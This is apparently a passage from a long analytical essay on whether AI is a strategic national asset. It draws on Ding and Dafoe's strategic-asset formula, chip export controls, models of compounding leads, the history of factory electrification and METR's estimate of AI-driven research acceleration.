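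The paper also suggests how this might happen. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors detect such disturbances extremely well, but they need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. If AI helped chemists find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, navies could spread sensors much more widely.

The factor of ten is an assumption meant to illustrate the stakes. In February the paper could cite no confirmed AI breakthrough in superconductors, and it called AI's capacity for truly surprising discoveries an open question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since largely settled that question for mathematics, but a proof doesn't require making new materials or testing equipment at sea. Even with the right material, a navy would have to build the sensors, place them across huge areas and deal with any countermeasures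 from the submarines' owners.

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times a rival's computing capacity could make discoveries decisively faster. The risk of war also depends on how AI's abilities grow with computing. If they improve smoothly, a country that is behind gains little by attacking its rival's data centres, but if some amount of computing suddenly brings a decisive advantage, that country has a much stronger reason to strike first. They suggest tracking how much AI output each country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency.

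The third pathway depends heavily on secrets. Some concern people's plans, which an AI might guess from patterns of behaviour. Others concern nature or mathematics, and anyone clever enough can rediscover them. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, and kept it secret for years until academics discovered it independently. A capable model could expose such a secret without a spy or leak.

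OpenAI sells models to governments and needs enormous amounts of computing, so it benefits if officials regard AI as central to national power and computing as a vital resource. The paper also concludes that governments need better information from AI laboratories, which would make companies like OpenAI more influential. To its credit, it avoids predicting dates and includes the views of people who doubt that AI will speed up science. OpenAI's interest is most apparent in the paper's choice of questions. None of the uncertainties it lists concerns a government's dependence on a private supplier, although the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic in the same month.

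### Political and organisational limits

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, makes a good case for lower expectations. He thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compares a military that can't to someone with a feast in front of them and their jaw wired shut. An army that buys a brilliant planning model still has to decide which officers may act on its advice, connect it to old equipment and train people to notice when it is wrong. Pruet and colleagues concede that the United States has over five million AI processors but hasn't yet found a way to turn their output into a fundamentally different kind of national power.

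Politics limits the use of any remaining advantage. Kevin Mandia, a security industry veteran, expects fear of American retaliation to keep hackers from cutting off electricity or seriously damaging critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Nuclear weapons impose a stricter limit, because a country that learned to find most of its rival's submarines would still have to fear retaliation from the ones it missed.

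One counterargument is that these limits constrain some uses much more than others. A hacking team has little to reorganise, because it is small, already works on computers and can try a new model the day it gets access. Threats of retaliation work better against governments, which have territory and assets to lose, than against criminals whom nobody can identify. Slow institutions can also make a technology more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues point out that experts who disagree about timing now mostly argue over two years or ten, both short compared with the time security institutions need to change. A country that adapts faster gains an advantage over a slower rival.

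The sceptics seem right about conventional forces, where equipment lasts for decades and a plan's success depends on the units that carry it out. Their case is much weaker for espionage and cyberattacks, because tests already cover most of what an operator would need to do. The remaining doubt is mostly about how models would perform against live defenders.

### Why it is harder to measure than revenue

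A model's security significance can't be checked the way its commercial significance can. Auditors can check a company's revenue, and each sale is a little evidence that a buyer found the model worth its price. But the people who know how well the NSA's hacking went aren't allowed to say, and the public learns only what somebody chooses to leak or announce. Agencies have reasons to hide their successes and to stress threats when they want a larger budget. Developers may exaggerate a model's power to impress customers or play down its dangers to avoid regulation.

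Even honest developers have to withhold evidence. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, because attackers would have used the details before anyone fixed the flaws. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some reports, so that outsiders can later confirm that the reports existed and are unaltered. It also paid security contractors to review 198 reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. These checks are useful but cover only a small part of the thousands of findings.

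A bigger difficulty is that many of the most important uses have never happened. Businesses buy AI every day, so a bad product soon loses customers, but nobody can run a war twice, once with a planning model and once without. Exercises help, though the opposing side may be less inventive than a real enemy. Deterrence is especially hard to judge because it succeeds when no attack comes, and none might have come anyway. Cyber capabilities also lose value when used, since a victim who discovers an attack can repair the flaw it exploited, so the most valuable ones often have no record to judge them by.

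AI development is harder for outsiders to observe than older military technologies. A satellite can photograph a shipyard, and other countries can detect a missile test, but Pruet and colleagues note that important AI research could take place inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. A photograph might show the building's size and cooling capacity, but not whether the computers are answering customers' questions or designing a better submarine detector.

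## When does a valuable technology become a strategic one?

Governments have called everything from wheat to satellites strategic, often because somebody wanted a subsidy. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to give the word a firmer meaning in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020). They reserve it for assets that deserve attention at the highest levels of the state, and they judge assets with a formula:

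strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's military or economic usefulness. Externality is how much of the gain or loss falls outside the firms and military bodies that make decisions about the asset, so they manage it badly if left alone. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership.

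Ding and Dafoe multiply the terms because a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. The three assets below are their own contrast cases, but the scores, from 0 to 1, are invented:

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| Basic science | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
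| Aircraft engines | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.34 |

Machine guns transformed warfare, but an army that wants them can order them and gets nearly all the benefit itself, so a president need not get involved. Basic science helps almost everyone, including rivals, who can read the same journals. Aircraft engines are slightly less important than either, but much of their benefit goes to the rest of the country's industry and air force, and rivals can't easily copy them. If each asset is scored on its importance, its benefit beyond the buyer, and how hard it is for rivals to copy, adding the scores makes the three look similar, while multiplying them gives engines more than four times the total of either of the others.

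The formula is only good for rough comparisons. Externality has no standard unit, so an asset that scores 0.4 isn't twice as strategic as one that scores 0.2.

### Three logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an asset's spillovers can favour one nation. One is cumulative advantage, where experience and scale build up until newcomers struggle to enter. Jet engine turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and a few companies have spent decades learning how to make them last. China's C919 airliner still flies on engines from an American-French joint venture. A company deciding whether to stay in the business has no reason to consider the skill's value to its country in thirty years.

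A technology can also become strategic through infrastructure spillovers, which arise when it improves many other parts of the economy or the armed forces. A nineteenth-century railway company earned fares and freight charges. Its railway also gave farmers along the line a market and let generals move troops quickly, and most of those gains stayed in the area the line served.

The last is dependence on suppliers. Before the First World War, German farms and explosives makers used nitrates from Chile. Each buyer chose the cheapest source and had no reason to consider how its choice would affect the whole country in a blockade. When the British navy cut the route, Germany had to expand synthetic production quickly.

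Some assets have all three. Large oil companies gained an advantage from their refineries and pipelines, cheap fuel helped nearly every other industry, and countries without wells risked losing their supply, as Japan did in 1941. Chips are similar. Manufacturers learn to avoid defects by making millions of them, and the chips go into cars, hospital scanners and missiles. Supply is also very concentrated. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

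The three logics can lead to opposite policies. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, moved its new warships from coal to oil. Oil made them faster and easier to refuel, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. He accepted dependence on foreign oil in return for a better fleet, and in 1914 the government reduced the risk by buying a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan raised the price of memory chips, which protected American chip makers at the expense of American computer makers.

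### Why the examples have dates

Ding and Dafoe attach dates to their examples because an asset is strategic only for a period. In 1940 Britain had a new device, the cavity magnetron, that made powerful radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. Germany lacked it until 1943, when it recovered one from a British bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. Radar is at least as useful now as it was then, but its nationalization score has fallen sharply because many countries make it and car makers buy it by the million.

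Steel followed a similar path more slowly. Around 1900 a country's steel output was a good guide to how many rails, ships and guns it could build, and few countries produced much. The world now uses far more steel, but dozens of countries make it, so a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another. A technology can therefore become more valuable and less strategic at the same time. The change can also reverse. China now makes more than half of the world's steel, and if enough mills elsewhere closed, other countries' dependence on it would become a serious worry.

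Chips remained strategic even as the military's share of purchases fell, because the rest of the economy came to need them and production became concentrated in a few places.

### American policy toward Japan

Ding and Dafoe tested their theory on the late 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in technology. They compared the industries that the US government treated as strategic with those that would have counted as strategic under the theory.

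The Reagan administration mistakenly treated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, as a strategic technology. In 1986 it negotiated limits on imports from Japan and Taiwan, partly on national security grounds. Factories needed machine tools, but they could also buy them from West Germany, Switzerland and Italy, so the risk that a foreign government would cut off America's supply was modest.

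Officials sometimes failed to recognize that a technology was strategic. Avtex Fibers, which owned a rayon plant in Virginia, was the only supplier of a yarn used in the rocket nozzles of missiles and the space shuttle's boosters. Few people in Washington had reason to think about rayon until Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, and NASA and the Pentagon had to arrange an emergency deal to keep the plant running. Officials also overlooked software, which was spreading through the whole economy while they worried mostly about hardware.

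These mistakes plausibly share a cause. A big industry that is losing sales has lobbyists and laid-off workers to draw attention to it, while a single plant that makes an obscure material may get no attention until it fails. A formula based on spillovers and substitutes, and not on how much an industry complains, should lead to fewer of these mistakes.

The case shows that the theory can provide a reason for disagreeing with what a government did, which a vague label could not. It can't show that the United States would have been better off following the theory. Ding and Dafoe knew how the rivalry had ended when they scored the assets, and Japan's long stagnation after 1990 makes American fears look more foolish than they may have looked at the time. Nobody has an independent measure of "strategic" to check the scores against. The verdict on machine tools, for example, is debatable. In the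 early 1980s Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, so at least some machine tools mattered a great deal. Perhaps the category was too broad. A harder test would be to publish scores for today's technologies and see which shortages and cut-offs surprise governments.

### Chips, models and services in 2026

"AI" is also too broad to score as a single category, so the table separates the chips that train and run models, the frontier models, and AI services (access to a model running on someone else's computers). The scores are again illustrative and treat the United States as the nation and China as the rival.

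| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| AI services | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Frontier models | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Chips score highest because rivals struggle to replace them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. Chips are also scarce enough that one country's purchase can leave another with fewer. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.

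The nationalization score for chips is below 1 because smugglers get some chips past export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Even so, 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

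Models cross borders much more easily than advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and during 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. American policy contributes to this. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips but not of open-weight models, so Chinese developers can build on models that American companies trained with chips China can't easily buy.

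A new model may still be very strategic for a short time. When Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to selected organisations, its nationalization score might have been 0.8, level with chips. The score would then fall as rivals caught up. A government that relies on such a lead has to use it within months, whereas an advantage in chips can last for years.

Services rank between chips and models. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But China can run its own models on its own machines, so it depends on American services far less than a country that rents most of its AI from abroad. Small changes to these guesses would reverse the order of services and models. Chips are more firmly in first place, since models would need a nationalization score of 0.8 to match them.

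### Infrastructure or oil?

Ding and Dafoe think infrastructure spillovers are the most important logic for AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to build one decisive system. The breadth of AI's uses supports this view. If a model can help in thousands of occupations, most of the gain will come from its use in places like hospitals, factories and government offices, and a country that used AI poorly could fall behind even if it had the best laboratory.

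The argument is weakest where it assumes that the benefits of AI stay in the country that develops it. A railway stays where it is built, but a factory in Osaka can rent the same model as one in Ohio. The spillovers favour the United States over a rival only if American organisations use AI better or the country controls something that others need. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) similarly concludes that investors should pay less attention to model rankings, which change every few weeks, and more to who owns what a model needs to be useful. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people used both open and closed models more, and demand for computing did not fall.

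The comparison with oil starts from those complements. People originally compared data to oil, as early as 2006 according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), and from around 2020 writers increasingly stressed AI's physical requirements. IAPS now compares computing power to oil in the Second World War, calling both valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce.

One objection is that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued after R1's release that American controls had pushed Chinese companies to find very efficient training methods, which would be even more powerful once China could make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if less computing power were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell theirs. Instead they are buying as many as they can. This is a good answer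 to the claim that scarcity helps overall, but it is less convincing about the long run, because controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. For now that industry is far behind, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Losing access to chips would hurt a country more slowly than losing access to oil. Fuel can be burned only once, so an oil embargo threatens to ground aircraft as soon as stocks run out, but a chip works for years. If the United States stopped all chip exports tomorrow, China's existing data centres would keep running, and the damage would come gradually as other countries installed newer hardware. A cloud company can switch off a foreign customer the same day, so cloud services are closer to oil in this respect than chips are. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected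 Climate Dividend* uses the term "AI coercion" for threats to withhold AI systems, networks or hardware in order to influence another country.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer a comparison with enriched uranium. They want governments to track high-end AI chips and keep them away from rogue actors. Chips are suited to tracking because they are physical objects with complicated supply chains. But many businesses need AI chips for ordinary work, while very few people need enriched uranium. Strict controls on chips would therefore cost far more than controls on uranium, and oil is the better guide to that cost.

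Chip exports pose a dilemma much like Churchill's. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Sales bring an American company revenue for research and may keep Chinese developers dependent on its products, but they also give a rival more computing power. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. If he is right about Huawei, the case for selling is much weaker, since China would have no good substitute.

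Ding and Dafoe's ranking was reasonable in 2020, two years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips. They tied their assessments to specific dates, and this one now needs revising. Infrastructure spillovers are still the main reason AI is valuable, but in 2026 dependence on chips better explains why one nation can gain at another's expense.

### Does a lead compound?

Cumulative advantage would matter most if a small lead in AI grew by itself until nobody could catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how this might happen once AI can do most human work. A country could then turn output into more AI workers, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. The essay uses the equation

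Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 25 years the larger has reached 4 and the smaller 1.33, so a twofold lead has become threefold. After 40 years they are at 10 and 1.67, a sixfold lead. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at two.

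The equation assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other. Forethought argues that with trade, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, though a group of allies could together have more than half. Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell to German factories, whose machines and workers AI can direct, so many of the new robots would be built in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

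Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks when a head start compounds and when it fades. His model follows two economic blocs and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A lead can grow without AI that improves itself if use generates data for better models and better models attract more use. The condition is

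βρ > λₓλ_z,

where β is how strongly use improves quality and ρ is how strongly quality increases use. The two λ terms measure how gaps in quality and use change by themselves, and are negative when the gaps tend to close. If both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows. With both at 0.1, it is 0.01 and the lead fades. In practice, wider use soon runs into a shortage of chips, after which the leader can grow its lead only by spending its extra income on hardware.

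Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth of the runs converged. In roughly half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining runs diverged slowly, with an average income ratio of only 1.3 by the end.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's parameters, so they aren't probabilities. In 96% of the cases of hundredfold dominance, λₓ was positive, meaning that better AI directly sped up the leader's further progress. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs should have had a positive value, which is enough on its own to make a lead grow in his model. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive λₓ, only 82, or about 5%, reached hundredfold dominance, and all but two of those involved reinvestment in hardware. The model also assumes that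 AI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably.

The argument that a lead compounds therefore depends mostly on self-improving AI, and secondarily on chips. Self-improvement also affects how well a lagging country could respond. Sytsma simulated a follower that responded once the leader was five times richer, by slowing the leader's progress and restricting its hardware. A medium-strength response prevented hundredfold dominance in 67.5% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 6.2% of those with it.

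The evidence so far suggests that Chinese developers are copying American advances more than the American lead is compounding. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and a compounding lead should have exceeded that range by now. But the difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months does not. The frontier now moves faster than it did in 2023, so a Chinese model seven months behind the best American model trails it by more in ability than it would have then.

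## Why do broad technologies take time to show their economic and military effects?

A lead in AI research does little for a country until its hospitals, factories and armed forces use the models. Adoption of earlier general-purpose technologies took decades. Electricity is the best-documented case, and most predictions of a slow start for AI rely on it.

### How factories electrified

In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order would have suited the work better. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were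 in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. Most early adopters put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories began dividing their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The last step, putting a motor on every machine and removing the shafts, became common only after the First World War.

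Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far productivity trailed adoption (both productivity columns use 1879 = 100):

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machines | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew from 5% of the power capacity in US factories to more than half, but output per hour worked rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, it rose by 72%.

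A motor that merely replaced a steam engine couldn't save much, because power was a small expense to begin with. Devine puts the whole cost of driving machinery at less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Halving it would have cut total costs by about 2.5%. The larger gains came from what owners could do once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space that belts had filled, and let in daylight through the roof. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said factories often got 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. (Crocker had also co-founded a company that made motors, but the US Government Printing Office, which had none to sell, reported a 15% gain in its pressroom.)

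*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes factories' slow electrification mostly to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Giving each machine its own motor also meant buying five to seven times as much motor capacity, because a shared motor only had to handle the average load. Toolmakers had to redesign their products, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their ranges. Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

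Most of these obstacles had eased by the 1920s. David and Wright find that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the rise in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. Comparing factories is a better test of electricity's effect than comparing decades, because the new immigration laws affected them all at once. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that manufacturers who electrified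 raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) traces this to the heavy spending on training and reorganisation that a new general-purpose technology requires. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as an investment, which is part of national output, but if the firm's staff spend a year redesigning how they work, statisticians count their wages as a cost and usually miss the value of the new methods. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build these uncounted assets, and too high later, when the assets help to produce things that statisticians do count.

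Suppose a firm with 100 staff sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them redesign its procedures around AI instead of doing their normal jobs, so annual sales fall to $9 million. The new procedures are worth the $2 million in sales given up to create them. In the third year everyone returns to normal work, and the procedures raise sales to $11.5 million. An accountant who treated the procedures like a $2 million machine might charge $0.4 million a year for wear and for the money tied up in them.

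| Year | Sales | Value of procedures built | Cost of using them | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $11.5m | 0 | $0.4m | 115 | 111 |

The firm's productivity rose by 11% without ever falling, but the official figures show a 10% fall followed by a 28% jump in a single year.

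When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected US data in this way, productivity at the end of 2017 came out 15.9% above the official level, largely because of hidden investment related to software. They found that AI's effects were "small but growing" at the time.

The correction depends on estimating assets that can't be observed directly. The three economists infer them partly from what investors will pay for companies, so a stock-market bubble could be mistaken for hidden capital. My example also assumes that the new procedures worked. If the redesign had failed, the firm would have wasted the $2 million, and the measured fall to 90 would have been correct. Weak productivity figures alone are therefore not evidence that a surge is coming.

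### Electricity and military power

Armed forces also have to reorganise around a new technology, and they have fewer chances to find out whether the reorganisation worked. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues, mainly from the example of electricity, that general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly, slowly and partly through civilian industry.

Electricity changed warfare a great deal through searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways of aiming guns. Dreadnought battleships could hit distant targets because electrical equipment measured the range and let one officer direct all the guns. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. People had expected electrical superweapons instead. In 1911 an American magazine imagined the wars of 1950, with invisible currents setting off the enemy's ammunition. Ding and Dafoe think people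 make the same mistake about AI when they concentrate on autonomous weapons, because they expect AI to have larger effects in intelligence, logistics, communications and decision support.

Electricity also strengthened armed forces through the factories that supplied them. It made mass production much easier, and in the Second World War American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

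Direct military uses of electricity took a long time to spread. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Ding and Dafoe traced two electrical innovations through several armed forces and found that even the leading forces did not use them widely until just before the First World War, and some others did not until after the Second.

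The most original part of the argument is that militaries depend on civilian industry to use broad technologies. In the years before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while private employers paid people with similar skills about $100. The army also preferred direct current but had to abandon it because running its own system alongside the utilities' alternating current cost too much.

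Russia shows what could happen without a strong civilian industry. Its armed forces trained scientists, paid for research and subsidised manufacturers. They jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904. But the country had few electrical engineers and imported essential components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages and took 100,000 prisoners.

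Another possible explanation is that Russia was poor and its army badly run. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, which needed a small group of specialists but no broad electrical industry. Russia did much better with these. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and one class of its submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines there. The test is clever, but the evidence is thin because Britain had sent only a few submarines to the Baltic, so the sinkings are a poor measure of the two navies' overall skill.

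The length of the delay also depends on which effects one counts. Ding and Dafoe date the end of the electrical transformation to the Second World War, when electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses. Measuring by wide use will always give a late date, but a single application can matter in combat long before armed forces as a whole have changed. Russia, for example, jammed radio signals in 1904, within a decade of the first practical radio.

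### Does adoption decide which nations rise?

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extends this reasoning from armed forces to whole economies. He argues that a country's rise depends more on adopting new technologies widely than on inventing them or dominating the most advanced industries, as is commonly believed. Widespread adoption, in his view, requires training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while the United States made wider use of computers. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan.

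The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that commercial AI could narrow the military gaps between countries. If military AI closely resembles civilian AI, it should spread quickly to armed forces around the world. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is different from adopting it. This reply works well for electricity, because a country that bought a dynamo still needed power stations, wiring and thousands of electricians to electrify its army. It is weaker for open-weight models, which a foreign army can download in an afternoon, although the army would still need people who could connect them to its equipment.

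Cause and effect are also hard to separate in Ding's cases. The American boom of the 1920s followed a change in immigration as well as the spread of motors. A country with good schools, plenty of capital and a large market will probably both adopt technology faster and grow faster, so adoption could be partly a result of economic strength rather than a cause of it. Ding's theory also treats inventing a technology and adopting it as separate jobs, done mostly by people. If AI can do much of both, a lead in invention may produce a lead in adoption.

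### The case for a slow spread

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of better models from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and they expect the last two steps to limit how fast AI spreads. Organisations change slowly, and regulators restrict AI where mistakes can kill people. AI that does well in tests may also do poorly in real work. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an outside study.

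Ding and Dafoe suggest that if the current wave of AI began with the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not appear until around the 2050s.

The adoption figures for 2026 give this view some support. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. Firms had expected almost exactly this share six months earlier, so there was no sudden rush to adopt AI. If the share keeps rising by about three percentage points every six months, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031.

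AI adoption looks much higher when it is measured by people rather than firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the firms have adopted it, but they employ 91% of the workers. Most of those 910 people may never use it, however. Surveys of individuals avoid this problem. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably used it even though their employer had not decided to adopt it.

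A graph that joins the Census Bureau's older and newer data on AI use will exaggerate growth, because the survey question became broader. The bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it began to ask about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

On any of these measures, AI has spread faster than electric motors did, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Motors took 26 years to reach a quarter of factory power capacity, while a fifth of American firms were using AI less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. However, a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses a chatbot, whereas the electricity figures measure the motors' share of all factory power. Even that share rose well before productivity did, because a factory that attached a motor to its old drive shafts counted as electrified.

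### The case for a fast spread

AI may spread faster than electricity did, partly because it reaches customers over networks that already exist. A factory owner in 1900 needed a power supply, wiring and new machines to use electricity, whereas a company can start using a better model the day it comes out, often through software it already has.

AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing free engineering help, because few customers knew how to benefit from electricity. A model that can write code and operate a computer can do part of what those engineers did. It can connect a housing association's rent records to its repairs system, convert old files to a new format and write the training guide for staff. The association must still decide whether to let the model send eviction notices, and who is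 responsible if one goes to the wrong tenant. AI can therefore remove much of the technical delay, but it does little to settle disputes about authority like the one that held up radio in the US Navy.

A third argument is that AI speeds up its own research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about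 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The exact speed-up is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

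Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this effect. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently and had not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If methods alone sped up, they must have sped up by more than the overall doubling, perhaps by a factor of 2.5. Researchers find better methods through their own labour and through experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple model is

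speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experimental computing).

If computing power grows no faster than before, its speed-up factor is 1, so labour must have sped up by a factor of 2.5², or about six. Cotra raises this estimate to around ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If better models keep increasing that speed-up, progress could compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

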